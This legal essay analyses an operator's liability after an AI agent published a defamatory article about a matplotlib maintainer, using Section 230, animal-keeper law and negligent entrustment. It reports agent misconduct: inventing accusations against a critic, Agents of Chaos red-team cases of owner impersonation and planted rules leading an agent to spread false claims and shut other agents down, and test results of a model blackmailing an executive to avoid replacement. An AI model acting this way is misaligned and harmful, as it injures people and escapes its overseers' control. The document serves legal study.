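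An operator's argument that the agent is the content provider should fail, because the statute defines a content provider as a person or entity and software is neither. The operator has a better argument that the model's developer is the provider, but the definition covers anyone responsible even "in part" for creating or developing the information. An operator who chose the task, supplied the personality file and ordered frequent blog posts fits that description fairly well. Developers are likely to agree, since OpenAI's defence against Walters relied on terms of use under which users "take ultimate responsibility for the content being published". Volokh thinks that developers have no protection for their programs' output either, because the programs compose new text rather than merely quoting someone else's.

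Section 230 can protect an operator whose agent passes on other people's words. Volokh explains that courts protect a person who copies a third party's online text into their own post, but not one who assembles a new accusation from words found in many places. An operator whose agent reposts a stranger's libel unchanged would probably be immune, even after a complaint, because courts have long applied Section 230 to people who refuse to take down third-party material. Someone who runs a website where other people's agents post would probably be immune too. Goldman's *Section 230 Applies to Articles by Huffington Post Contributors* describes a Delaware ruling that protected the Huffington Post's owner from liability for seven articles by outside writers. MJ Rathbun's article was a new composition, so the agent's operator would gain little from the statute, except perhaps for any passage the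 agent had copied whole.

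## Animals: liability for known dangerous tendencies

If Shambaugh had to prove that the operator was careless, the case would depend largely on what the operator had reason to expect from the agent. Courts have long asked this about the keepers of animals. Under the laws of Hammurabi, nearly 3,800 years old, an owner owed nothing if his ox gored a passer-by to death in the street. But if the local authorities had warned him that the ox gored people, and he had neither blunted its horns nor controlled it, he owed half a mina of silver for the death of a free man.

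### Wild and domestic animals

American courts treat wild and domestic animals differently. Under the current rule in section 22 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, reproduced in Lewis & Clark Law School's *Strict Liability*, anyone who owns or possesses a wild animal is strictly liable for the physical harm it causes. An animal counts as wild, whatever its individual temperament, if it belongs to a category that people have not generally domesticated and that is likely to injure someone unless restrained.

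An English case, *Behrens v Bertram Mills Circus* (1957), applied a similar rule. A small dog frightened a circus elephant, which knocked over a booth and injured a performer inside. The judge accepted that this well-trained elephant was no more dangerous than a cow, but held the circus liable because elephants as a species are dangerous. Illinois Courts' *Animals* (2003), a set of model jury instructions, limits such liability to injuries from a danger that is characteristic of the species or that the keeper had reason to know about, so a visitor who trips over a sleeping tiger would need a different kind of claim.

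For domestic animals, section 23 requires more: the animal must have a dangerous tendency that is abnormal for its category, the keeper must know or have reason to know of it, and the harm must result from it. LawShelf, an online law course, calls this by its traditional name, the "one free bite" rule. The name is misleading because warning signs other than a bite can be enough.

In *Flanders v. Goodfellow*, which New York's highest court decided in April 2025, a dog weighing about 70 pounds slipped past one of its owners at the front door and bit a postal carrier in the shoulder. The owner testified that he had never seen it growl or bare its teeth. Two other postal workers swore that it had regularly snarled at them, slammed into the windows and tried to bite them through the glass, and that anyone at home would have noticed. Halligan (2025) wrote for the court that a jury could find that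 the owners should have known of the dog's dangerous tendencies.

The words "should have known" are slightly broader than the Restatement's "reason to know". Under the Restatement, a person has reason to know a fact if the information they already have would lead a reasonable person to infer it, and should know it if a reasonable person would have found it out. An operator who has never opened an agent's instruction file may have no reason to know what it contains, but a court could still decide that they should have known.

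*Flanders* also changed the law on negligence. In *Bard v. Jahnke* (2006), a breeding bull injured a carpenter working in a dairy barn. The carpenter argued that breeding bulls are dangerous as a class and that the defendants should have restrained this one or warned him. The New York court rejected his claim and barred all negligence claims over domestic animals. Halligan's opinion overruled that part of *Bard*, as most states already allowed such claims. A victim in New York can now rely on either the owner's carelessness or the particular animal's known abnormal tendency, without having to prove both.

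### Statutes in California, England and Germany

Some legislatures have dropped the knowledge requirement for dogs. Under section 3342 of California's Civil Code, a dog's owner is liable for a bite in a public place, or to someone lawfully on private property, regardless of the dog's past behaviour or what the owner knew of it. Owners still have some defences. In *Priebe v. Nelson* (2006), the California Supreme Court held that a kennel worker could not use the statute against the owner of a dog in her care, because she had accepted the risk of bites by taking the job. Matplotlib's maintainers had not accepted a comparable risk from agents, since their rules required a human behind each contribution.

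England's Animals Act 1971 also separates dangerous species from others. For a dangerous species, section 2(1) makes the keeper liable without proof of knowledge. For any other species, section 2(2) has three requirements. The damage must be of a kind that the animal was likely to cause unless restrained, or that was likely to be severe if the animal caused it. That likelihood must come from characteristics that are unusual in the species, or usual only at particular times or in particular circumstances. The keeper must also have known of those characteristics.

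The House of Lords interpreted the second requirement broadly in *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003). Something frightened several horses in a field at night, and they broke through the fencing and ran onto a main road, where one collided with a car. Bolting is normal for a horse only when it has been frightened. The judges held by three votes to two that this was enough, so the keepers were liable although nobody had proved them careless. On the same reasoning, an agent that stops being polite only when someone rejects its work could meet the second requirement, even if most agents do the same. The third requirement is harder for a claimant to meet than the American rule, because the keeper must actually have known of the tendency.

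In Germany, section 833 of the Civil Code makes the keeper of an animal liable for injury to people and damage to property without proof of fault. The keeper of a domestic animal that serves their profession, business or livelihood has a defence if they prove that they supervised the animal with reasonable care, or that such care would not have prevented the harm. In 2010 the Federal Court of Justice refused this defence to a non-profit association that kept horses for therapeutic riding.

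None of these rules covers harm to reputation alone. If a legislature extended them to AI agents, an operator's liability after an agent's first attack would vary widely from rule to rule.

| Rule | Knowledge the claimant must prove | Operator's position after a first attack |
|---|---|---|
| Wild animals, section 22 | None | Liable, if agents count as a dangerous category |
| Domestic animals, section 23 | Knew or had reason to know | Liable only if there were earlier warning signs |
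| California dog-bite statute | None | Liable |
| Animals Act, section 2(2) | Actual knowledge | Liable only if the operator knew how the agent might react |
| German Civil Code, section 833 | None | Hobbyist liable; a business can prove careful supervision |

The German rule would be harsher on the matplotlib operator, who had no known business, than on a company that runs a thousand agents for profit. This seems backwards, since the company can more easily insure itself and pay for supervision. But it makes sense to require the operator to prove careful supervision, because the operator has message logs that the victim lacks.

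### Warning signs before the matplotlib attack

Section 23 would probably not help Shambaugh much. The attack came eight hours into the agent's recorded run of GitHub activity, and nobody has reported an earlier one. He would therefore need to show a lesser warning sign, comparable to a dog's growl.

The best candidate for a warning of dangerous tendencies is SOUL.md, the file with instructions such as "Don't stand down". Not every odd trait counts as a warning. In *Vigue v. Noyes* (1976), an Arizona court found no evidence of a dangerous tendency in a horse that had damaged its stall by kicking at flies, was a "real good eater" and sometimes stopped so abruptly that its owner slid off. An instruction to have strong opinions is similarly innocuous. "Don't stand down" is closer to a warning, particularly for an agent that may blog and answer strangers without asking first.

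The harm must result from the tendency the keeper knew about. An operator who expects an agent to argue stubbornly about code does not necessarily expect it to research a volunteer's life and invent details. A strict liability claim over the article would probably fail unless the logs contain earlier insults or accusations. An operator who wrote the combative lines could still have been negligent.

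No second victim came forward, but one would have had a much stronger claim than the first. The operator had by then heard about the hostile reactions, and the agent ran for six more days with little more than advice to be more professional. Section 25 of the Restatement would reduce the damages of a victim who had carelessly contributed to the harm, for example by baiting the agent.

### What researchers and developers have found

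An operator can also learn about agents from other people's experience. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which twenty AI researchers spent two weeks talking to six OpenClaw agents and trying to make them misbehave. Each agent ran on its own virtual machine and had persistent memory, email, the chat service Discord and an unrestricted command line. Four used Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model with freely downloadable weights, and two used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

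The experiment closest to defamation took place after the two weeks and involved one agent, Ash. The team had already found a weakness in how Ash identified its owner. Ash detected the deception when a researcher copied the owner's display name in a Discord channel where they had already been talking, but when the same researcher opened a new private channel under that name, Ash took the researcher for its owner and followed orders.

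A researcher used this trick to tell Ash that someone called "Haman Harasha" was trying to harm Ash's owner and all Jews, and ordered it to spread the news as widely as possible. The name is Hebrew for "Haman the wicked", the villain of the Book of Esther. Ash emailed the accusation to its full mailing list and to others. It also tried to post on Moltbook, but an unrelated suspension prevented this. Within minutes, participants were asking the researcher about the message.

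This shows that an agent can publish a serious accusation without checking it. A person posing as the owner supplied the accusation and ordered the agent to distribute it, so the incident is not evidence that agents attack people on their own initiative. Shapira and colleagues looked for possible failures rather than measuring how often they happen, and they also record attempts that failed, including one in which an agent repeatedly refused to forge the sender of an email.

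Their agents also showed surprisingly little initiative. They rarely used timers to pursue goals and usually asked for detailed instructions, even after an owner told them to act autonomously. This could help an operator argue that nobody would have expected a campaign like Rathbun's. But the study was still under way on 10 February, so Rathbun's operator could not have relied on its results before the attack.

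The study does illustrate notice. When the researcher ordered the email about Haman, the team already knew that Ash obeyed people who posed as its owner by using the owner's name. If the owner of such an agent left it connected to a mailing list and a real impostor did the same thing, the victim could argue that the owner knew of the tendency that caused the harm. The impostor would be liable too.

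Developers have published evidence of coercion by AI agents. In June 2025 Anthropic reported tests in which 16 models from several companies acted as agents in fictional firms. Shapira and colleagues cite its finding that models with access to sensitive information sometimes took harmful actions when they faced replacement or a conflict of goals. In one scenario, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail an executive over an affair in 96 percent of runs. The testers had deliberately left the models few other ways to reach their goals, and many operators now use much newer models, so the figure is weak evidence of how often a current agent would do this. It also measures threats rather than false accusations. But the results were public months before the matplotlib attack, and operators could have learned from them that a model may use personal information against someone who stands in the way of its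 task.

### Is the species the model, the software or the configured agent?

Sections 22 and 23 both compare an animal with its category, so a court would have to decide what category an agent belongs to. The language model is an obvious choice because it produces the words, but the model alone is a poor guide to what an agent will do. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file. Both used Claude Opus 4.6, but Doug refused and Mira complied.

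The agent software is no better as a category, because OpenClaw can run many different models with many different instructions. The configured agent, with its model, instruction file, memory and accounts, is more like an individual animal than a species. If each configured agent were its own category, none of its tendencies could be abnormal for that category, and section 23 would never apply.

The most workable category is agents that do similar work. A court would then compare MJ Rathbun with other agents that submit code and discuss it with maintainers, and a readiness to attack people would be abnormal in that group. If that readiness became common, however, it would no longer be abnormal, and operators would escape strict liability under section 23 even though their agents had become more dangerous.

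In *Rhodes v. MacHugh*, a Washington case about a ram, Siddoway (2015) discusses the Restatement's suggestion that courts might consider whether one gender of a species is unusually dangerous. According to LexPlug's summary, the court declined to create strict liability on that basis. Strict liability still required the owner to know that this particular ram was dangerous, and negligence law already required care in proportion to the animal's character. The same approach would work for AI agents. Warning signs in one configured agent could support a claim based on its known tendency, while general knowledge about a model or about agents would determine how much care is reasonable.

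In Insurance Business' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, the legal scholar Anat Lior goes further and compares AI with a tiger, whose owner must pay if it escapes and bites someone, whatever precautions the owner took. She concedes that this view is not currently popular. It would spare victims from having to prove that the owner knew of the danger. But section 22 applies to categories of animals that are likely to cause injury unless restrained, and the public evidence of harm by AI agents so far consists mainly of laboratory demonstrations and a small number of incidents. Lior's approach would also treat an assistant that only manages its owner's calendar like one that publishes articles about strangers.

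### Copies, new models and edited instructions

One terrier's bite is weak evidence that another terrier will bite, but copies of an agent have much more in common. If an operator runs ten agents with the same model, instruction file and permissions, and one of them attacks a critic, the operator has good reason to worry about the other nine. They may behave differently, since a model's output is partly random and each agent accumulates its own history, but the rule for animals requires a keeper to know only of a dangerous tendency.

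Misconduct by a stranger's agent is weaker evidence of what an operator knew. If the two agents share only a model, the argument resembles the one about breeding bulls in *Bard* and fits better in a negligence claim. If they share the instructions that apparently contributed to the attack, the evidence is much stronger. Anyone who copies Rathbun's published SOUL.md into a new agent and gives it a blog would struggle to claim that a similar attack surprised them. The model's developer may receive complaints about thousands of agents, and so may know about a dangerous tendency long before any operator does.

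An operator's knowledge of an agent's dangerous behaviour should usually still count after a change of model. The knowledge belongs to the operator, and it remains relevant as long as the behaviour may have come from something that stayed the same, such as the instructions or the absence of review. Rathbun's operator switched between models from several providers, and an operator might argue, as an animal's owner could not, that each switch produced a new agent with a clean record. An operator who replaces the model, rewrites the file and tests the result would have a better case. The Goodfellows had sent their dog to a trainer for two weeks, but the court still let the claim go to a jury, noting that the dog had fought with another dog there.

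An agent can also change without its operator's involvement, by rewriting its own instructions. Similarly, a dog can turn fierce, and a keeper who lives with it can be expected to notice. The equivalent for an operator is to read the agent's instruction file from time to time, which takes a few minutes and requires no expertise.

Reading an agent's main instruction file will not always reveal its dangerous tendencies. In *Agents of Chaos*, one researcher persuaded the agent Ash to help write a "constitution" for a Discord server and to keep a link to it in its memory. The researcher could still edit the document and later added "holidays" with special rules. Ash followed them and tried to make other agents shut down. After another edit, it removed people from the server. Ash's owner could have read the whole main instruction file without finding these rules. A court might reasonably excuse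 an operator for the first incident of this kind, but not if the operator knew that the agent followed instructions in documents that strangers could edit.

### Robots as animals and the objections

Scholars proposed applying animal law to machines well before language models could run agents. Schaerer, Kelley and Nicolescu argued in 2009 that the owner of a semi-autonomous machine should be liable for negligent supervision, as the owner of a domestic animal is. In a later paper, they and a colleague suggested banning or restricting dangerous robots, modeled on the rules for dangerous dogs. Duffy and Hopkins (2013), in *Sit, Stay, Drive*, preferred strict liability for the owners of self-driving cars. They reasoned that dogs and computers are both property that can act independently, and that dog law compensates victims without discouraging ownership.

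In her book *The New Breed* (2021), Kate Darling, who studies relations between people and robots, draws on rules for animals, from goring oxen to pit bulls. The measures she considers include licences for owners, mandatory training and disclosure of risks, according to a review with the same title by Grommé, Odendaal and ten Berge (2023). These measures could teach operators about dangers before anyone gets hurt.

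In the Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026), Harvard Law School lecturer Jordi Weinstock compares AI agents to animals, sorting them by how dangerous they are and how closely they are tied to a responsible person. A Pomeranian is fairly harmless and has a clear owner, while a wolf is dangerous and has none. He calls the agent in the rejected-code case a fox, meaning that it posed relatively little danger, had no owner and was beyond control. This does not fit the operator's account, in which someone configured the agent, MJ Rathbun, sent it messages and apparently could shut it down. It was more like a dog without a collar, whose owner is hard to find but still liable.

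Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio think comparing robots to animals is misleading. They argue that people design robots completely and understand their circuits and code, whereas an animal's keeper can only train it. They would still hold people liable for robots, but as somewhat unpredictable manufactured products. The legal scholar John Danaher replies in *Are robots like animals?* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2019) that nobody has complete knowledge of a complex robot and that some software is opaque even to its makers. Danaher's argument is more convincing for language models, because developers cannot reliably predict what their models will write. An operator who downloads an agent program is also more like someone who acquires a dog than like a manufacturer.

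Danaher adds that keepers could control animals far more tightly, for instance with electrodes in the brain, but that most people would find this cruel. That objection doesn't apply to an operator who makes an agent wait for approval before it publishes, unless agents turn out to have moral status. The law can therefore hold operators to a stricter standard of control than dog owners.

Scholars also disagree about the foreseeability of harm. Microsoft's chatbot Tay began posting racist abuse on Twitter within a day of its release in 2016. According to The Regulatory Review's *Robots Are People Too…Maybe* (2019), the legal scholar Ignacio Cofone would make liability depend on how far Microsoft could have foreseen this, because tort law rarely holds people responsible for what they cannot foresee. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) argues that treating AI as property works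 adequately for predictable harms, as with an owner who should know that a dog can bite, but less well for harms that nobody could predict. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, proposes strict criminal liability for users where a risk is common knowledge. Under that proposal, the public record of agents' misconduct would become more important with every incident.

### Which parts of animal law fit agents

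The most serious objection to applying the animal rule to defamation is that animals make no factual claims. Unlike a bite, which is an injury whatever the dog's reasons, an accusation is defamatory only if it is false. Accurate criticism is often valuable, so a tendency to criticise people cannot count as dangerous in itself. The claimant would have to show that the agent tended to publish invented facts, or to keep contacting people who had asked to be left alone.

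Strict liability for false accusations would also conflict with *Gertz*, which requires some fault even when the claimant is a private person, at least on matters of public concern. American courts could not apply section 23 directly to the matplotlib article, but they could use its knowledge test in a negligence claim, asking what the operator had seen the agent do and what a reasonable person would then have done.

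The other differences make that question easier to answer. A dog's owner must infer its temperament from behavior such as growling, whereas an operator can read much of an agent's temperament in plain English and search its past messages. Because agents can be copied, one incident can serve as a warning about many of them. But a rule based on what operators knew gives them a reason not to look, which is a good argument for asking what they should have known.

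The case for strict liability is stronger where the harm does not depend on what an agent writes. Under section 21 of the Restatement, an owner whose livestock stray onto someone else's land is liable for the physical harm they do there, even if they had never strayed before. An agent that floods a stranger's inbox resembles straying cattle more than a biting dog, but existing law does not make its operator strictly liable. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), the California Supreme Court held that a former employee's mass emails to Intel's staff were not a trespass to its computers, because they neither damaged the system nor impaired its operation. That reasoning would not cover an agent that sent enough messages to make a mail server fail.

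## Entrusted instruments: liability for handing dangerous means to an unfit user

The operator of an AI agent gives it accounts, a blog and permission to use them. Negligent entrustment concerns that decision. The standard example is lending a car to a friend who is obviously drunk. If the friend hits a cyclist, the friend is liable for the driving, and the lender is separately liable for handing over the keys.

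The cyclist must prove that the lender supplied the car or permitted its use, that the borrower was unfit to drive it, and that the lender knew this or had reason to know it. The unfitness must also have led to the injury. If the drunk friend was waiting at a red light when the cyclist rode into the back of the car, the drinking did not cause the injury and the lender owes nothing. The loan itself must also have contributed to the accident. If the friend had already returned the car and was driving someone else's, it did not.

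### Sections 308 and 390

The Restatement (Second) of Torts contains two versions of the rule, and the differences matter for AI agents.

| | Section 308 | Section 390 |
|---|---|---|
| What the defendant provides | A thing or an activity under the defendant's control | A chattel, meaning movable property |
| How | By permitting its use | By supplying it, directly or through someone else |
| The user | A "third person" who intends or is likely to act dangerously | Someone likely to do so through "youth, inexperience, or otherwise" |
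| Knowledge | Knows or should know | Knows or has reason to know |
| Harm | Harm to others | Physical harm to the user or to others the supplier should expect to be in danger |

Hjelm (2026), in *Wilson v. Gurney*, rejected a claim for negligent entrustment of a house because section 390 covers only chattels, and declined to extend it to land and buildings. A mother in Maine who was away from home had let her 18-year-old daughter invite ten to fifteen friends, on condition that there was no alcohol and everyone left by about midnight. As many as a hundred people came, and an intruder shot a guest who had walked him out of the house. The guest sued the mother for negligently entrusting the house to her daughter. Maine's earlier negligent entrustment cases had nearly all concerned vehicles.

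A GitHub account is not land, but it is hardly movable property either. The guest had relied only on section 390, so the Maine court did not consider section 308, which covers activities as well as things. Publishing on a blog is an activity that an operator controls, so section 308 is the better basis for a claim about accounts and publishing rights. It also refers to "harm" rather than "physical harm", although a claim over an article would still have to satisfy defamation law.

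The Ohio Court of Appeals (2012) described a split among Ohio's appellate districts over whether a person who controls a vehicle but does not own it can be liable for entrusting it. Requiring ownership would favor the operators of AI agents, since GitHub owns the service on which their agents post.

### What a supplier has to know

Most entrustment claims depend on what the supplier knew about the user. In *Vento v. Avis Rent a Car*, Chung (2026) rejected such a claim, writing for the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania. Avis had rented a car to a driver who showed a foreign licence but no international permit, and who then seriously injured Anthony Vento in an accident. Vento argued that Avis had ignored its own screening procedure, but under the company's policy staff "may" ask for a permit. Chung added that even breaching a mandatory policy would not show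 that this licensed driver was dangerous, or that Avis had any warning of it.

The opinion is not binding precedent, but its reasoning would help an operator who skips a recommended safety setting. Skipping the setting may be careless, but it does not prove that the agent was unfit or that the operator knew it was.

The gun shop in *Delana v. CED Sales, Inc* (Supreme Court of Missouri, 2016) had a much clearer warning. In June 2012, Janet Delana telephoned the shop and begged the manager not to sell a gun to her daughter, Colby Weathers. She explained that Weathers was severely mentally ill, had bought a gun there the month before and had tried to kill herself. She gave the manager her daughter's full name, date of birth and social security number, and predicted that Weathers would return when her disability payment arrived. Two days later the manager sold Weathers a gun, and within an hour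 she had killed her father with it. The owner had trained his staff never to refuse a customer who passed the background check.

The trial court had ruled that a sale could not be an entrustment, following earlier Missouri decisions that a seller gives up the item permanently. The Missouri Supreme Court disagreed because section 390 applies to anyone who "supplies" a chattel, and the official comment lists sellers alongside lenders and donors. It sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether the shop was liable.

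A 2005 federal statute protects gun sellers from most lawsuits over crimes that other people commit with their products, but it allows claims for negligent entrustment. Delana therefore lost her ordinary negligence claim but kept her entrustment claim, although both arose from the same sale.

Families of people killed in the 2012 shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School lost on the same theory. Adam Lanza had killed twenty children and six staff with a semiautomatic rifle that, according to the families, his mother had bought in 2010. The families argued that the manufacturer, distributor and retailer had negligently entrusted a military weapon to civilians. Palmer (2019), in *Soto v. Bushmaster Firearms International, LLC*, rejected the idea that merely selling a legal rifle to the public makes companies responsible for crimes, though he allowed a separate claim about the marketing to proceed.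 Trial News, a publication for plaintiffs' lawyers, explains that the entrustment claim failed because nobody alleged that the sellers knew their direct customer was likely to use the rifle unsafely. The sellers knew at most that some buyers would be dangerous, unlike the manager in *Delana*, who had been warned about one named customer.

In *Brief of Amici Curiae*, Engstrom, Lahav and other law professors (2017) had urged the Connecticut court not to require knowledge about a particular person. They argued that negligent entrustment is ordinary negligence applied to a common situation, and that a dangerous plan can be sufficient warning. One of their examples is *Short v. Ross* (2013), in which a rented truck ran into pedestrians at the Harvard-Yale football game. The injured woman alleged that the rental company should have known the truck would carry alcohol through a dense crowd, not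 that it knew anything bad about the driver. A Connecticut trial judge let her claim continue.

They would have courts apply the usual formula for negligence, from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A defendant is careless if B < P × L, where B is the burden of a precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. Suppose reading an agent's post before it goes up costs the operator $2 of time, and one unread post in 10,000 does $30,000 of damage. The expected damage is $3 per post, which is more than the $2 cost of checking, so skipping the check is careless even though almost every post is harmless.

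The Connecticut court did not adopt the professors' view, but courts elsewhere still could. That view would help people harmed by agents, because an operator seldom gets a call like Delana's about an agent but always knows what the agent is supposed to do.

### An operator gives accounts to an unfit agent

Under this rule, an AI agent can be either the unfit user to whom someone gives accounts or the dangerous thing that someone gives to an unfit person. Only the second role is conventional. The entrusted items in the cases that Engstrom and colleagues collected include a crane, a golf cart, a slingshot, a horse and a dog. As the dog shows, an entrusted thing can act for itself without becoming the user.

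An operator who connects an AI agent to a blog is treating the agent as the blog's user. Section 308 can probably cover the blog as the entrusted instrument, but it does not currently cover a user that is not a person, so a court would have to extend the rule to the agent.

A court could avoid that step by applying ordinary negligence, which Lawfare describes as the general default for harm by an AI agent's developer or user. The judge would then ask whether a reasonable person would have let this agent publish without review. Entrustment cases would still help show how much warning an operator needed. Ayres and Balkin reach a similar result from the law on principals, the people on whose behalf agents act. A principal can be liable for carelessly training or supervising a human agent, and Ayres and Balkin would likewise hold people liable for deploying an AI program that lacks proper training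 and control.

*Acting with AI* (2026) instead compares "autonomous drift", in which an agent departs from what its user wanted, to an employee's departure from the job for private purposes. It also applies strict product liability. The employee comparison could favour operators, because an employer usually escapes vicarious liability for an employee who has really abandoned the work. An entrustment claim would still be possible, because it depends on what the operator knew when handing over the accounts.

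### A developer or vendor supplies an agent to an unfit operator

The rule fits much better when a company supplies an agent to a dangerous person. The user is human, and after *Delana* a supplier in Missouri cannot avoid liability by arguing that it sold the product. Software may not be a chattel, but a company that runs it on its own servers keeps the control that section 308 requires.

The company must also know something about the customer. Anyone can download a free program such as OpenClaw, and its developer doesn't know who most of the users are. A claim that some users were bound to misuse it would probably fail for the same reason as the entrustment claim in *Soto*. By contrast, a company that runs a model on its own servers has an account for each customer and may also have complaints and safety alerts about that account.

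No court appears to have held an AI agent's operator liable for negligent entrustment. The closest case, *Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), concerns a chatbot and its user. In a complaint to a California court, a woman suing as Jane Doe makes negligent entrustment her first claim. She alleges that OpenAI let her former boyfriend keep using ChatGPT while he stalked her. According to the complaint, ChatGPT wrote dozens of reports for him that portrayed her as an abuser in clinical language, including one that gave her a "Final Score" of 26 percent, and he circulated such reports to humiliate her.

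Doe alleges that OpenAI had two warnings about the man. In August 2025 OpenAI's automated safety system flagged his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" and deactivated it. An employee then restored it, although it contained conversations with titles such as "Violence list expansion". In November Doe reported him herself. OpenAI replied that her report was "extremely serious and troubling" but, she says, did nothing more. Police arrested him in January 2026. If she can prove this, OpenAI was warned about a particular person, much as the gun shop was in *Delana*.

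The Volokh Conspiracy quotes Doe as alleging a duty to take reasonable care in deciding whether to "provide, restore, or continue access". The word "continue" matters because a company that hosts software can withdraw access at any time, whereas a gun seller has no control of the gun after the sale. A warning that arrives after the company first grants access is therefore still relevant to whether it took reasonable care.

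According to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI in April to keep the account locked until 6 May and to give the man's chat logs to Doe's lawyers. OpenAI said it first learned of the situation the day before she sued and suspended the account that day. The temporary order did not decide whether her entrustment theory is legally valid.

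The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026) raises the concern that a judge who can cut someone off from ChatGPT might also be able to cut them off from Gmail, even though the user is not a party to the case and cannot defend his right to speak. A broad duty to refuse customers would create a similar problem without a court order, because companies might drop people over false complaints. An operator, however, can take a blog away from an agent without stopping anyone else from speaking.

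Model providers would be hard to sue for negligent entrustment over the matplotlib article. The operator had split the agent's work among several providers, and most of the operator's messages were too short to reveal much. Nothing public suggests that anyone had warned a provider about the operator.

### An employer gives an agent to an untrained employee

Suppose a letting agency gives a trainee an AI agent to answer online reviews through the company's accounts. The trainee does not know that the agent can invent facts, and the agent accuses a tenant of fraud. Section 390 lists "inexperience" as a kind of unfitness, and the company's training records would show what it knew about the trainee. The rule fits this case quite well, apart from the questions about chattels and physical harm.

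A claim for negligent entrustment also adds very little. The company already has a duty to train and supervise its staff, and it would normally be vicariously liable for a trainee's careless mistake at work. The claim would need much the same evidence as one for careless training, so in most cases it amounts to ordinary negligence. The tenant would still have to prove more than a missed training course because, by the reasoning in *Vento*, a breach of company policy alone does not show that the trainee was unfit or that the company had notice.

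Negligent entrustment can make an employer liable for harm that involves an off-duty employee. In *Collins v. Arkansas Cement* (1972), one of the cases that Engstrom and colleagues discuss, an employee obtained cherry bombs, which are powerful fireworks, from his employer. On a Sunday afternoon he gave one to a fifteen-year-old girl, who gave it to a six-year-old, and it exploded in the child's hand. The employee was not doing his job at the time, and the federal appeals court considered negligent entrustment the only basis for holding the company liable. It upheld a verdict for the child because the company had reason to know how people were misusing the cherry bombs. A company might face a similar claim if it knew that staff used its AI agents for private quarrels and an employee then used one to harass a former partner.

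### Does the user have to be a person?

An operator's lawyer would object that an agent cannot be an unfit user because it is not a legal person. Sections 308 and 390 both describe the user in human terms. A deeper objection is that software has no legal duties, so it cannot be negligent in the legal sense. *Negligent Entrustment*, an article on Colorado law, explains that the supplier can be liable only if the user was negligent too.

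The usual reply is that the supplier is liable for its own wrong. The Colorado article also supports this, since a court must separately find that the supplier was careless in supplying the object. The user may bear very little blame. In *Delana*, the state concluded that mental illness had left Weathers unable to appreciate that her actions were wrong, yet the claim against the gun shop went ahead. In *Bosserman v. Smith* (1920), a Missouri court held a defendant liable for selling dangerous fireworks to two young children, and courts often treat very young children as incapable of negligence.

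Those users were still human, so the cases do not settle the question for AI agents. But requiring negligence by the user makes sense because it excludes accidents that a fit user would also have had. A court could exclude the same kind of accident by asking whether the agent's conduct would have been negligent if a person had done it. Ayres and Balkin would support this test, because they argue that people should not get a lower duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI one. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, similarly calls it a legal fallacy to treat AI systems as independent agents with no principal behind them.

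A reader who commented on Shambaugh's blog summed up the operator's defence as "Maybe I left the gun where the monkey could find it". A sensible judge would not excuse the gun's owner on the ground that monkeys are not legal persons, though the judge might well call the case negligence instead of negligent entrustment. The distinction would usually make no difference to an agent's victim. It mattered to Delana because a statute that protects gun sellers barred her negligence claim, but no similar statute gives the operators of AI agents a general immunity from such claims.

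### What the matplotlib operator knew when setting up the agent

A court would have to decide what the operator knew and when, whatever it called the claim. The operator's instructions for the blog included one to "document engagement on GitHub". This is awkward for the operator, because engagement on GitHub means dealing with other people, so the operator had asked in advance for public posts about those dealings.

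Shambaugh would need evidence that the operator knew this agent was unfit for the job. The history of the SOUL.md file is the best place to look. Even if the agent added "Don't stand down" itself, the message logs may show that it told the operator, because the file's instructions were to notify the user of any change. It would be much more damaging to the operator to have received and ignored that notice than for the agent to have made the edit silently.

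Earlier blog posts could also matter, because the operator sometimes asked the agent "any blog updates?" and presumably read some of the answers. An earlier post that insulted another maintainer would have given the operator a real warning, but nobody has reported such a post.

The operator also has reasonable evidence in their favour. Shambaugh was struck by how unremarkable the file was. He found no jailbreaks, the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training, and he quotes another blogger who called the file "a very tame configuration". It also included a rule against being "an asshole". In *Wilson*, the Maine court counted the mother's rules for the party in her favour, even though her daughter had broken them. The operator could make the same argument about this rule, but it came with the assurance that almost everything else was "fair game".

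On the public evidence, a claim based on the set-up would probably fail in a court that followed *Vento* or *Soto*, because nothing shows the operator knew this particular agent was likely to attack someone. It would have a better chance under *Short*, because the operator knew the agent would publish unread posts about its dealings with strangers, research on how agents behave was already available, and reading each post first would have taken a few minutes.

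### What the first complaints revealed

When the agent reported hostile reactions, the operator replied, "you should act more professional". This reply shows that the operator understood the problem to be the agent's conduct and not just its code, but it does not show what the operator had learned about the article.

The wording of the agent's messages would therefore be crucial. If a message only mentioned unhappy maintainers, the operator would have learned from it that the agent was annoying people. If it named Shambaugh, linked to the article or repeated his complaint that the article contained invented details, it would have been a warning like the one Delana gave. Server records or browsing history might show whether the operator then opened the article. The time of each message also matters, because the article gained readers with every hour of delay.

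What the operator learned at this stage, after the article was online, cannot make the original decision careless. It could support a claim that the operator was wrong to let the agent keep its accounts, since section 308 covers anyone who permits a use, and permission can continue from day to day. Doe's claim against OpenAI relies on the same idea. The operator could have revoked the agent's access to GitHub and the blog, read the article and then decided whether to restore access. Instead, the operator told the agent to behave better, which is a weak precaution for software that had apparently just broken a rule against being unpleasant.

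### What the operator knew during the next six days

After Shambaugh's rebuttal, the story spread widely on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. Shambaugh suspects that the operator saw the reaction and was too interested in the experiment to stop it. The logs could confirm this. They would prove that the operator knew what the agent had done if they included a message to the agent about the publicity, a visit to Shambaugh's blog, or a draft of the operator's statement from before the day it appeared.

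The operator would then find it hard to deny knowing that the agent was unfit to publish without review. Lack of control would also be a weak defence, because the operator eventually posted a statement on the agent's blog and so could probably have removed the article too.

By then, however, there was less harm left to prevent, because the agent had apologised and did not attack anyone else. Shambaugh could claim only for the additional damage from those days, for instance if an employer or client found the article on 15 February and decided not to work with him. Liability for damage from the first day would still depend on what the operator knew when setting up the agent, and the evidence of that is much weaker.

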